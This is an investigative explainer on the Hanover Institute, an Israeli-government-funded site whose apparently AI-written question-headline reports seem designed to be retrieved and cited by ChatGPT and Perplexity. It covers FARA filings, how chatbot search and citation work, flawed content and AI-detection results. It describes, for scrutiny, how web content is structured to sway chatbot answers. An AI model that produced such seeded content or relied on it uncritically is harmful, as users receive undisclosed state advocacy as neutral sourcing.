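# How the Hanover Institute tried to get its reports cited by AI chatbots

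## The case in brief, and how a chatbot finds its sources

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that looks like an American think tank's. It began publishing reports on Israel and the Palestinians on August 6, 2026, and had 124 of them by August 14. The reports have footnotes, tables of contents and an even, academic tone, but no researcher signs them. When journalists ran samples through detection software, it classified them as AI-written. The institute apparently does not exist as a legal entity anywhere, according to a Guardian investigation summarized on the Israeli news site Ynet in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026).

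The Israeli government pays for the site. A notice at the foot of its pages says that Piro, a New York media company, distributes the material on behalf of Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group, which acts for the Israel Government Advertising Agency, known as LaPam. Piro also registered the site with the US Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires agents of foreign governments to disclose their work. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes the site's defense of its missing bylines: "a finding should stand or fall on its sources."

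Politico broke the story on Friday, August 14, and several other outlets followed before the end of the month. They focused mainly on the apparent audience for Hanover's reports, which was chatbots. Almost every Hanover headline is a question of the kind people type into one. When Politico put neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, an AI search service, both referred to Hanover's material, according to the summary in Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* reports that half of Americans now use chatbots, and gives this as part of the reason a government would bother. CTech's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) points out that a chatbot gives one composed answer where a search engine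 lists competing pages, so each source behind that answer may carry more weight.

The claim that Hanover wrote for chatbots is a fairly safe inference. Responsible Statecraft noted in *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) that the agreement Piro filed with the Justice Department does not state any aim of influencing AI. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and to counter misinformation about Israel. But a month earlier, he had advertised on LinkedIn that Piro could shape what chatbots tell people about a client.

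### From a question to a cited answer

One Hanover report is titled "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?", referring to the Israel Defense Forces. A user might type the same question into ChatGPT. The core of the chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. On its own, the model can use only what it learned in training, so it needs a search system to use a page published last week.

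Part of the work happens before the user types anything. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to visit the Hanover site, and a search company has to add those pages to its index, a searchable store of pages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs a crawler called OAI-SearchBot, which site owners can allow or block with a line in robots.txt, a small file of instructions for crawlers. OpenAI also sometimes sends queries to outside search providers, according to its help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, so the index searched may belong to another company. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's ordinary search index and be eligible to appear there with a snippet, a short excerpt under the title. Google warns site owners that it may not crawl, index or serve a page even if the page meets every condition.

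Once the question arrives, the model produces either an answer or a request to search. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google shows AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, only when its systems determine that they add something, and they often do not appear. This step matters greatly to Hanover because the dispute over whether the IDF is the most moral army in the world is years old. A model could write a passable answer from its training alone, and then nothing that Hanover published in August 2026 could reach the user. The question in another Hanover title, "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?", much more clearly needs a search.

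If the model does search, it usually turns the user's words into one or more new search queries, a practice known as query rewriting. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, for something narrower, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025." To give an invented example, the question about the IDF might become "IDF most moral army claim evidence", followed by a query about civilian casualties or the laws of war. Saved details about the user can also affect the rewriting, so two people who ask the same question may trigger different searches. A headline that copies a user's question therefore helps only to the extent that the rewritten query resembles the question.

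The search system looks up each query in the index and ranks what it finds. OpenAI discloses little about the ranking, except that it uses multiple factors intended to bring up relevant and reliable information and guarantees no one a place. The model usually gets back much less than a full page. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents a similar search tool that returns a title, an address and a snippet of content for each result. A Hanover report runs to about 4,500 words on average, so the competition is often between passages, and the opening lines matter if the system picks them as the snippet. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens with a flat reply to its own headline, "No court has entered a verdict on war crimes in Gaza", which would make sense in a snippet on its own.

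The model takes in a limited amount of text from the ranked results. The fullest public description of this step is in OpenAI's guide for developers who build web search into their own programs. It says a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) can run a search, open a page from the results, look for a particular passage on that page, and refine its searches. A standard limit applies to how much text the searches may return, and the space for search material holds at most 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very roughly 95,000 English words. Hanover published more than 560,000 words in its first nine days, so even a model that opened nothing else could not take in the whole site at once. In practice it would get a few passages, alongside others from Wikipedia, newspapers, human rights groups and other sources that ranked well.

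The model now writes its answer from those passages as well as from what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, where retrieval is the search for documents when the user asks a question. It is hard to tell afterwards where a given sentence came from. A sentence about the IDF may restate a retrieved passage, come from training with a retrieved passage as support, or combine several sources that disagree. If the results seem inadequate, the model can reword its query and search again before it replies. AWS adds that its tool leads the model to tell the user when the results do not support an answer, rather than fill the gap from training data.

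Finally, the chatbot attaches citations, which are links or source names, to its answer. According to the developer guide, OpenAI keeps one record of the links in the answer, which it describes as only the most relevant references, and another, often longer, of every address the model consulted. This difference matters for judging any influence campaign. ChatGPT users may find a "Sources" button that lists other relevant links alongside the cited ones, but most presumably look no further than the links in the text. OpenAI cautions that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open a source and check that it supports the answer.

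### Retrieval and training

A web page can affect a chatbot's answer by retrieval or by training. Crawlers, rather than the models themselves, scan the web, and the text they collect can end up in a search index, in the training data for a future model, or in both. Accounts of the Hanover case sometimes don't clearly distinguish the two routes. 404 Media, for example, describes language models as "continually scanning the internet to inform their responses."

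Retrieval can get a new site cited within days. Hanover published its first reports on August 6, and eight days later Politico reported that two chatbots were citing the site. The answer usually includes a link, so readers can see that the chatbot used the site. It is also easy to block a site from being retrieved. Once a search company drops it from its index, searches of that index no longer return it, and developers who use OpenAI's search tool can block up to 100 web domains.

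Training takes far longer and leaves much less visible evidence. Training data is the text that a model learned from before its release. A Hanover report can have an effect this way only if a company collects it, keeps it when filtering the data, and then trains a new model on that data. Training adjusts a very large number of the model's internal values a little at a time, with no record of which document changed which value. If the model later repeats a claim it learned from Hanover, it will usually do so without a citation. Taking the website down would not change a model that had already learned from it.

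The AI companies treat the two routes separately. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot for search and a different crawler, GPTBot, for material that may go into training, and a site owner can allow one and refuse the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has a similar pair, ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. So a page that appears in a chatbot's search results may or may not end up in a training set, and an outsider cannot tell from the answer. The citations that Politico saw in mid-August almost certainly came by retrieval, since the pages were about a week old at most. CTech also distinguishes raising the volume and visibility of certain sources from retraining or modifying ChatGPT.

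### Generative engine optimization

The trade that tries to exploit these systems is called generative engine optimization (GEO). Its practitioners shape web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, use and cite it. Gizmodo calls it a cousin of search engine optimization (SEO), the older business of getting pages to rank high in Google and other search engines, and notes that Israel is far from alone in using it. Most of the customers are companies with something to sell. The two practices differ mainly in what counts as success, since SEO seeks a high ranking and visits to the page, while GEO seeks a sentence in the AI's answer and can succeed even if nobody opens the page.

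People disagree about whether GEO is a separate craft. Google rejected the idea in a 2026 guide, saying that optimizing for AI search is still SEO, according to The Keyword, a site that covers search marketing. This is plausible for Google's own products, because Google says the way its search engine finds and processes pages is still the core of how its AI systems reach them. The claim is harder to assess for ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not list its ranking factors. In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Scott Stouffer, the founder of the firm Market Brew, said it is a misconception that anyone can persuade AI systems directly. He thinks clients can structure and source their information so that the systems are more likely to retrieve it, which is a modest claim for someone in the business and fits how the search features work.

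### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

When people ask whether a campaign like Hanover's "worked", they may have any of four things in mind.

| Outcome | What has happened | What an outsider needs in order to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed | A search company has stored the page | A search that brings the page up, or the company's own records |
| Retrieved | A search for some question has returned the page to the model | The full list of addresses the model consulted |
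| Cited | The answer carries a link to the page or names it | The answer itself |
| Changed the answer | The answer differs from the one the model would have written without the page | A comparison of answers with and without the page |

None of these steps guarantees the next. Many indexed pages never appear near the top of the results for any query. Chatbots often don't cite pages they retrieve, which is why OpenAI's list of consulted sources is usually longer than its list of citations. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also distinguishes in its documentation between the sources a search finds and the links that appear in the text.

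A missing citation is hard to interpret. In April 2026 Axios searched ChatGPT for information about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the websites in an earlier Israeli campaign, and the answer cited none of the campaign's sites. The index may have lacked the pages, the pages may have ranked too low, or the model may have received them and linked to something else. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, and each would mean the campaign fell short for a different reason.

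A count of citations can overstate or understate a page's influence on chatbots' answers. Hanover's report on the "most moral army" question, for example, mentions a 2022 poll in which 47 percent of Israeli Jews agreed with the description. A chatbot might link to Hanover for that number and otherwise write what it would have written anyway, or it might cite the report in order to disagree with it. A retrieved passage could also shift the wording of an answer, say toward stressing that no court has ruled, while the chatbot links to a better-known source that makes the same point.

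Establishing the fourth outcome would require asking the same question many times, both with the page available and with it blocked, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the finding that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in reply to neutral queries, which is the third outcome. According to Politis's summary, Politico itself cautioned that the citations do not prove that the campaign had influenced the models' overall output.

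## What the government filings and contracts establish

Most of what the public knows about who ordered Hanover's reports, and for how much, comes from paperwork that Piro had to file with the US Justice Department. The Foreign Agents Registration Act allows people to promote a foreign government's views, but those who do so in the United States on that government's behalf must register with the department and disclose the relationship, their activities and their pay, according to a guide to the law by Everything PR, a public relations trade site. They must register within ten days of taking on the role and before starting the work. They must then report every six months, and send the department a copy of any political material within 48 hours of distributing it. The material must carry a conspicuous statement of who is distributing it and for whom.

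Individuals who do more than clerical work file their own short form. Timothy Piper, who founded Piro with Daniel Rosenberg, completed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2026) on June 2. Registrants report their citizenship, occupation, services, pay and recent political donations. Piper described his services only as "Strategic communications and media relations services". Registrants sign under penalty of perjury, so the filings deserve more trust than a press statement, but the law evidently allows very brief answers.

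### From LaPam to Piro

On June 2, Piro filed its contract and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), in which it named its direct client as Havas Media Germany GmbH, in Frankfurt, acting on behalf of LaPam. Piro ticked "Government of a foreign country" as the type of client. It listed LaPam as the government agency it represents and Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz as the officials it deals with. Piro attached its work order from Havas but no agreement between Havas and LaPam, so the papers do not show how much LaPam pays Havas or what share Havas keeps.

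Piro's *Registration Statement* (2026) describes the firm as a New York corporation dating from 2010 and owned equally by its two founders. Piro expected to reach the "General Public", in English, through websites and short-form video platforms it had not yet chosen. It had not yet received or spent any money for this client, or distributed anything.

The work order is dated April 30, more than a month before Piro registered. That does not prove Piro missed the ten-day limit, because the ten days begin only when a firm becomes an agent, and Havas made all the dates in the order subject to "contract execution and client approval".

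### The $900,000 video pilot

Havas titled the April order "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and divided it into six items.

| Item | Amount | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and content development | $190,000 | Audience research, messaging, scripts in several versions, a plan for testing them |
| Production oversight and creative direction | $80,000 | Supervising the video production, editing and quality control |
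| Production hard costs | $400,000 | Directors, crews, on-camera talent, locations, equipment, post-production, music |
| Distribution advice and program evaluation | $95,000 | Launch and channel strategy, monitoring, a final evaluation |
| Strategy and media consultation fee | $35,000 | Choice of platforms, work with the team that buys advertising space |
| Measurement and analytics | $100,000 | Fees for an independent measurement company, tracking, data analysis |
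| Total | $900,000 | |

The largest item by far is for shooting and finishing videos. With the $80,000 for oversight, production takes up more than half the budget. The rest looks like spending to test several versions of a video on social media and measure which did best. The order doesn't mention reports, articles or a think tank, so dividing the $900,000 by Hanover's first 124 reports would not show what each report cost. Some of the strategy money may have helped Hanover, but nothing in the order indicates that it did.

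Some outlets also treated the contract's value as money already paid. Responsible Statecraft reported that Piro "has received $900,000 from the Israeli government", and 404 Media described the two orders as invoices and wrote that Havas had paid the second. But the April document is a work order with every service date still "TBD", and Piro swore in June that it had received nothing so far. The Jerusalem Post, which went through the filings after Politico did, more carefully noted that they show what the contracts are worth but not whether anyone paid the full amount. Piro's first six-month report, covering June to early December 2026, should show how much it received.

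### The $100,000 content order

A second, much smaller order fits Hanover better. On July 29 Piro notified the department of a work order from Havas, dated July 20 and titled "Fact-Based Content Initiative". According to The Jerusalem Post, the work was for Israel's Foreign Ministry. The order covered strategy, research, editorial development, production and distribution planning for "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects that the client and the ministry would choose. The price was $100,000, in two monthly installments of $50,000. According to Politis's summary of a Politico report, Politico tied more than a dozen Hanover articles to this order.

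404 Media dates this second order to June 20, but July 20 is almost certainly right, since Everything PR's *Israel's FARA Firms* (2026) also lists a July 20 contract, which Piro filed on July 29. The July date would have left 17 days to prepare for the site's first reports on August 6, rather than nearly seven weeks.

Two of the reports carry dates that complicate this timeline. *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is dated June 25, and *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) is dated July 7. Both pages are marked "updated August 6", and Piro filed both on August 7. The work may have begun before the July order, under the April pilot or an earlier project. The site does mention an "original founder", whom neither it nor the filings identify. Or someone may have backdated the pages.

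On July 22, two days after the date of the second order, a subcontractor named Hai Tran registered under Piro as a "Digital Strategist", for a flat fee of $50,000. The Jerusalem Post found nothing in the filings that establishes a connection between Tran and Hanover. The timing fits, and the fee equals one installment of the content order, but Tran could just as well have been hired for the video pilot, which had a budget for distribution and measurement.

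The two orders come to $1 million. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Israel has spent more than $100 million on influence in the United States under FARA since 2023. Hanover itself may have been very cheap. If the whole $100,000 had gone into the first 124 reports, each report of some 4,500 words would have cost about $800. The cost could be even lower, because by late August Piro was also filing articles from a second website.

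### Filings after mid-August

Hanover tells its readers that Piro files every report with the U.S. Justice Department. The department's index of filings has far fewer entries than Hanover has reports. The numbers in the file names start at 1 on August 7 and had reached 38 by August 14, when Hanover's site had 124 reports. One filing may hold several reports, so this gap does not show that Piro left any out.

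Hanover published 73 reports on August 12 and 13, but the index lists only one filing from August 13 and one from August 14. It then lists 16 from August 23, which might mean Piro was clearing a backlog.

At least one of the 16 was new, however. It is a page from a different site, IsraelFact's *What Does Israel's Nation-State Law Actually Say?* (2026), dated August 20 and filed under Piro's registration number. If the page went online that day, Piro filed it about a day after the 48-hour limit. The index gives only the type of each document, so the other 15 could be more IsraelFact pages, late-filed Hanover reports, or a mix. Five more filings followed between August 26 and September 4. Piro had also added another person, Ashira Solomon, to its registration on August 19, five days after Politico's story, so the work evidently continued despite the publicity.

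By September 22, IsraelFact had published at least 119 articles in a month, according to Thakker's *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (2026). Its headlines, like Hanover's, are questions, such as "How Many Moslems Live in Israel?" Thakker attributes the site to the same $1 million effort. No later contract has come to light that would explain it otherwise. When Everything PR updated its list of Israel's American contractors on November 26, the July order was still the latest Piro agreement on it. The list also includes a separate contract from October, in which a firm called Starboard agreed to run a 120-day "persuasion pilot" for Israel for $500,000, through a different intermediary.

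### From contract to intent

In a filing made under oath, Piro ticked the box for "political activities" and explained that its work "may include communications activities intended to influence the U.S. public". Under FARA, political activities include any attempt to sway part of the US public on American policy or a foreign government's interests, and they don't have to involve elections. In another passage, quoted by 404 Media, the firm wrote of "factual, source-supported informational materials" that would educate the public about Israel. Piro does not name a chatbot or a language model as a target in any of its filings.

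The evidence on that point comes from elsewhere. It includes the question headlines, Piro's advertised AI service, and technical traces of Res, a startup that helps brands get recommended by AI models. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026), an article in +972 Magazine, attributes the discovery of the Res connection to Piro's filings, but Politico found it in technical markers on the site, according to the passage quoted in Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* For its early report about the Rothschilds, the institute put the same 20 questions to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search and compared the results, so the people behind Hanover were thinking about what chatbots tell users.

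Another Havas subcontractor, Clock Tower X, stated in its 2025 FARA filings that it aimed to influence GPT-style systems. This makes it more plausible that Havas wanted something similar from Piro, but it also shows that a contractor with this aim could state it openly, which Piro did not do.

Rosenberg told Politico, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, that Piro puts "accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and answers false claims about Israel. This reply defends the content but leaves open whether Piro chose the format with chatbots in mind. Havas, LaPam, the institute and the Israeli embassy did not respond to Politico's questions, according to Politis.

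The filings and contracts are good evidence that whoever built Hanover wanted chatbots to use it. They are much weaker evidence that Israel spent $1 million on influencing chatbots, because nine-tenths of that sum belongs to an order mainly about video. The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings do not show which videos or other websites came out of the pilot. They also do not identify Hanover's researchers.

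### How open the site is about its origins

The notice at the foot of Hanover's pages begins "This material is distributed by Piro, Inc." Responsible Statecraft took the notice to mean that Piro created the institute, but it covers only distribution.

Elsewhere on its site, Hanover calls itself government-funded and, because of that funding, does not describe itself as "independent, nonpartisan or neutral", The Jerusalem Post reports. It asks readers to judge the work by its sources and methods. It says it does not name its researchers because the reports follow a common institutional standard and because the subject attracts harassment. The institute does not consider this meaningful anonymity, since the notice and the public register both identify the company responsible.

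This can reasonably be described as open advocacy. Governments often argue their side abroad, and FARA exists so that they can do it publicly. A notice at the bottom of Hanover's pages identifies the government behind them, and readers can check it by looking up registration number 7732. Many advocacy groups in Washington disclose less about their donors.

The case against Hanover is mainly about how it presents itself. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that the site was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank", down to the generic name and the red, white and blue design. The institute gives no address. As Wullman noted, its terms of use place it under the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" without naming the state. People generally expect a public policy institute to have scholars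 and some independence from its funders. Hanover's name and layout encourage that expectation, although its notice and self-description contradict it.

*Israel's flailing chatbot army* reports that the site originally claimed to operate without external funding. The article doesn't say when, and the notice was in place when Politico reported on the site on August 14. If the article is right, Hanover gave some of its first readers false information about its funding.

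IsraelFact's disclaimer, which begins "Israel pays for this site," is much plainer than Hanover's. Hanover's notice names a New York company and a German one before the Israeli agency, and it appears at the bottom of a page that may run to thousands of words. It is at least debatable whether that notice counts as the conspicuous statement FARA requires.

Putting the notice in a footer matters even more if the main audience is chatbots, because the snippet or passages a model receives can easily leave it out. Even if the model receives the notice, its answer may omit it. A person reading a sentence in ChatGPT credited only to "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" would see the name of an apparent think tank but not the disclosure.

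## What the reports contain and how they were written

Hanover published its first 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, within days of its site's launch, according to Wullman, who relays the Guardian's count. Almost 354,000 of those words appeared on August 12 and 13, an average of about 177,000 a day, compared with about 29,000 a day on the other seven days.

A researcher who could research, write and check 1,000 words a day, which is quick for text this full of statistics, would need 560 working days to produce the nine-day output. Finishing it between August 6 and August 14 would take 62 people working every day. Writing the reports of August 12 and 13 within those two days would take 177 people.

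But the texts may have been ready earlier. At least seven Hanover pages carry dates between June 25 and June 30, including *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) and *Two National Counts of Antisemitism Differ Fivefold. What Explains the Gap?* (2026). If those dates are real, about 15 writers working weekdays from late June could have produced everything by mid-August.

A staff of that size could have kept up the pace, but the budget makes human authors unlikely unless money from the video pilot also went into the reports. Spread over 560 working days, the $100,000 content order comes to less than $180 a day per writer, with nothing left for charts, design or management.

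### The common form

The copies that Piro filed with the Justice Department follow nearly the same plan. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's report on war crimes is a full example. Its headline is "Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?", with a short answer underneath that no court has entered a verdict. A dense opening paragraph repeats the answer with names, dates and figures. The report then has five "Key Findings", eight sections with questions as headings, several charts and tables, a section on methodology and limitations, a conclusion, eight frequently asked questions, and a list of sources.

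Including the headline, the page has 17 questions. The filed reports on anti-Zionism, chatbot bias and explainer videos have 10 to 12 each. If the rest are similar, Hanover answered more than a thousand questions in its first 124 reports.

This form probably helps a search system match a passage to a user's question, although nobody outside the search companies can measure by how much. Each additional question on the page makes it more likely that one will resemble a rewritten query. The answer usually comes in the first sentence below the question, so the passage makes sense without the rest of the report. The text also repeatedly reintroduces its subjects. The war-crimes report identifies COGAT three times as a unit of Israel's defense ministry, and gives COGAT's figure of 1,778,363 metric tons of food entering Gaza at least six times. The repetition is tedious for anyone reading the whole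 report, but it makes a single passage complete when read on its own.

The same features could also serve human readers. FAQ pages existed long before chatbots, and many real think tanks open their reports with key findings. Alice Lee, the NewsGuard analyst who called the site a mimicry of a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that it seems designed for Americans who are curious about the conflict, whether they arrive through a search engine or a chatbot. She also said that language models favor concrete statistics and strong citations, and that all of these articles have them.

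404 Media noted that the articles cite real sources but do not link to them. The war-crimes report also omits its most important sources from its list. Its central facts come from an arrest-warrant decision by the International Criminal Court and from findings by a UN commission of inquiry, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, but none of the four appears among the 13 listed sources. Five of the 13 are Israeli government publications. The omissions are serious because Hanover asks readers to judge its work by its sources.

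### A misread study of chatbot bias

"Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?", one of the June-dated reports, is a good one to check because its main source is public and its central numbers cannot all be right. It opens with a 2024 study in which researchers tried to get six models to produce biased content. The attempts reportedly succeeded between 0 and 76 percent of the time depending on the model, "averaging 75.7%" across eight categories of bias.

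The report's chart shows scores for six models: 0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37.6 for GPT-4, 61.4 for the larger of two Llama models, 64 for GPT-4o, 69 for Mistral and 76 for the smaller Llama. The average is about 51 percent.

Hanover combined two different measures from the cited paper in one sentence. In *Desert Camels and Oil Sheikhs*, Saeed, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) tested the models with 100 prompts in each of eight categories, including women's rights, terrorism and religion. The range from 0 to 76 percent is for one category, labeled "Anti-Semitism", while the 75.7 percent is an average over all eight.

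| Figure | Models | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 76% | All six | "Anti-Semitism" only |
| 51.3% (average) | All six | "Anti-Semitism" only |
| 75.7% (average) | Five, without Claude | All eight |
| 64.6% (average) | All six | All eight |

In their results, Saeed and colleagues describe 75.7 percent as the average across all models, but the figures in their table average 75.7 percent only when Claude is excluded. Hanover repeated the error and attributed the average to six models.

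Hanover makes a worse mistake by presenting the study's results for the "Anti-Semitism" category as the rate at which people could push each model into antisemitic content, which the study did not test. Saeed and colleagues define that category as the stereotype that Arabs are inherently anti-Semitic, and they counted an attempt as a success when the model's response amplified a stereotype about Arabs.

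The whole study is about prejudice against Arabs. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked each model whether various negative descriptions fitted Arabs or Westerners better, and the answers were more negative about Arabs in 38 of 48 combinations of model and category. Hanover's report leaves this out. The word "Arab" appears in it only once, in the paper's title in the source list. Hanover tells readers that there is no cleaner figure for race alone, because the available tests combine race, ethnicity and religion, although its main source compares one ethnic group directly with Westerners.

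The claim about antisemitic content appears five times in the report, in the key findings, the body, a chart, the conclusion and the frequently asked questions. This is a drawback of a format that lets every passage stand alone, because a chatbot could retrieve any of the five and none would alert the model or the user to the error.

The error may well be honest. A person or language model could make it by copying the row labeled "Anti-Semitism" from the results without reading the definition in the appendix, although the paper's title and abstract give plenty of warning. The error presents evidence of bias against Arabs as evidence of antisemitism, the subject Hanover was supposedly set up to study. The report is fairly careful in other respects. It labels the paper a preprint, meaning it had not been peer reviewed, and separates what users can force a model to produce from how it behaves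 in ordinary use. But Hanover promises evidence on "today's leading AI chatbots", and by August 2026 the six models were about two years old or more.

Checking the main source would have caught this mistake, but apparently nobody did between June 25, the date on the page, and the update on August 6. One bad report isn't enough to estimate the error rate of the other 123.

### Recurring framings

According to Wullman, the Guardian found that the reports consistently frame evidence in ways that blunt criticism of Israel. It found that 20 of the 124 reports state that no court has issued a final verdict on an accusation such as genocide or apartheid, and that 55 attribute casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events." Eighty-eight reports cite the same 2022 study of Facebook comments a total of 454 times, about five times each.

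The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's war-crimes report is right that there has been no verdict. It correctly explains that the International Criminal Court needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" to issue an arrest warrant but proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, and that the court does not try people in their absence. There can therefore be no verdict until a state carries out the warrants, and the lack of one is weak evidence about what happened in Gaza. Yet the report gives the lack of a verdict as its answer directly under the headline, followed by the findings of the UN commission, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty.

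The answers depend heavily on how Hanover words its questions. In the frequently asked questions, Hanover answers "Has any body found that Hamas committed war crimes?" with "Yes", citing a report by the UN commission. The same commission also found that Israel had committed war crimes, but the headline question about Israel doesn't ask whether any body has found this, so Hanover gives the answer about courts. A later section names all three bodies that made findings against Israel, but a chatbot that receives only the page's opening lines may not see it.

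Hanover attributes both Israeli and Palestinian figures to "a party to the events," which is good practice, though by the same standard its own reports also come from a party to the events. On the Israeli side, the war-crimes report warns that COGAT's food tonnages are based on what suppliers declared, because nobody weighed the goods at the crossings.

The Facebook study is also real and peer-reviewed, with a fairly narrow scope. Its three researchers classified about 4,500 comments posted on the pages of leading British, French and German news outlets during the fighting of May 2021. They judged 26.9 percent of the 1,504 British comments antisemitic, and about 13 percent of the French and German ones. The comments are from Europe and predate the Gaza war by more than two years. Hanover describes its subject as antisemitism in the United States.

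The war-crimes report puts the study under a heading about whether the legal accusations coincide with "measured shifts in attitudes toward Jews", but the study is a single snapshot and cannot measure a shift. The report also highlights that the apartheid analogy appeared in 5.2 percent of the antisemitic British comments, or about 21 comments. The researchers had already classified all of these as antisemitic, so the figure cannot show how often people who make the analogy are antisemitic. The Hanover Institute makes much the same point in its report on anti-Zionism, warning that the percentages do not make the analogy antisemitic in itself. The war-crimes report has only a more general caveat, that the studies do not test whether any legal accusation is accurate.

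Responsible Statecraft noticed that many reports end by linking their topic to rising antisemitism, often citing the same studies. A chatbot answering a question about bombs, aid or prisons could therefore draw on a Hanover page's passage about antisemitism.

### Reports that contradict Israeli officials

Some of the reports are awkward for the government that paid for them. The Hanover Institute's *Have Israeli Heavy Bombs Wiped Out Entire Families and Neighborhoods?* (2026) begins its answer with "Yes" and cites a Reuters report that one air strike killed 35 members of the Hamdan family. In a report on 20 American campuses, the Hanover Institute (2026) calls foreign funding a "weak" explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has blamed foreign money for hostility to Israel at American universities. The number of incidents correlated much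 more strongly with the number of protest arrests (0.81) than with foreign funding (0.40). Cornell disclosed the most foreign funding, $4.2 billion, but ranked in the middle for incidents.

The Hanover Institute's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026) includes a section on whether most of those killed were civilians. The answer given is "Yes, on the measured share that exists." The paper cites 2025 press reports about an Israeli military intelligence database in which civilians made up 83 percent of the dead. It also notes that the Israeli military's internal estimate of Palestinian deaths, about 70,000, is close to the 71,667 the Gaza health ministry reported.

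These passages count against the idea that Hanover simply repeats official claims. Whoever or whatever wrote the reports may have just reported what the sources showed. The passages could also be tactical, since a source that admits unwelcome facts looks more trustworthy on everything else. One sentence favors the tactical explanation. The report says the 83 percent figure comes from the Israeli military's own records, "which is what makes it usable as a concession". People make concessions when they are arguing for a position, and Hanover describes itself as a research institute that takes no policy positions, so it should have nothing to concede. But this is only one sentence, and both explanations could be true.

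The reports do not always agree. The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) found 50 contested claims stated as fact in 19 of the 36 videos, 30 of them aligned with the Palestinian narrative and 19 with the Israeli one. One of the 30 is a statement in a Guardian video that Israel has killed more than 64,000 Palestinians in Gaza and that the real toll is probably much higher. The 64,000 figure is below the Israeli military estimate that Hanover cites elsewhere.

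### Evidence of AI authorship

Responsible Statecraft ran 12 randomly chosen Hanover articles through GPTZero, a popular tool that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero classified 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. 404 Media ran three articles through a rival tool, Pangram, which classified them as entirely AI-written apart from the bibliographies.

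A detector scores each text and labels it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. GPTZero measures how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies, while Pangram uses a neural network trained for the task. A false positive is a human text that the detector labels as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

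The detectors flagged every Hanover article in both samples, so the concern is false positives, which were rare in recent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with AI-written counterparts. The human passages included news articles, blogs, résumés and excerpts from novels. GPTZero, Pangram and a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, each wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of them, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work.

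The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions in 2026. Neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of 495 human passages, a third of them scientific. Out of 297 passages that AI models wrote from a simple prompt, Pangram missed none and GPTZero missed two. Both did worse when the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, missing about a tenth of the passages overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones. If a detector had labeled a Hanover report human, that would therefore have been weak evidence that a person wrote it, since a model imitating academic prose can often go undetected. An "AI" label is much stronger evidence, because neither detector flagged any of the human passages.

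Neither study tested think-tank reports. Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long, while Hanover's reports run to thousands of words and are full of figures and legal terms. If something in Hanover's house style caused a false positive, it could do so in every report, and 12 results would be little better evidence than one. Jabarian and Imas also point out that it may be difficult to distinguish between different uses of AI, such as writing a whole text and rephrasing a person's draft. The Hanover results are compatible with either. Pangram classified the bibliographies as human-written, but this doesn't show that a person compiled them, since a list of names and titles that other people wrote would probably look human anyway.

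The samples are also too small to give an exact share, even if GPTZero was right every time. If only 78 percent of Hanover's reports were AI-written, a random dozen would all be AI-written about one time in twenty. The true share is therefore probably higher than 78 percent, but it could be 85 percent or 100 percent. The sample of three articles is even weaker evidence, because all three would be AI-written about one time in eight if only half the reports were. "Mostly AI-written" is a fair description of the site as it stood in mid-August, but the samples don't support "entirely AI-written."

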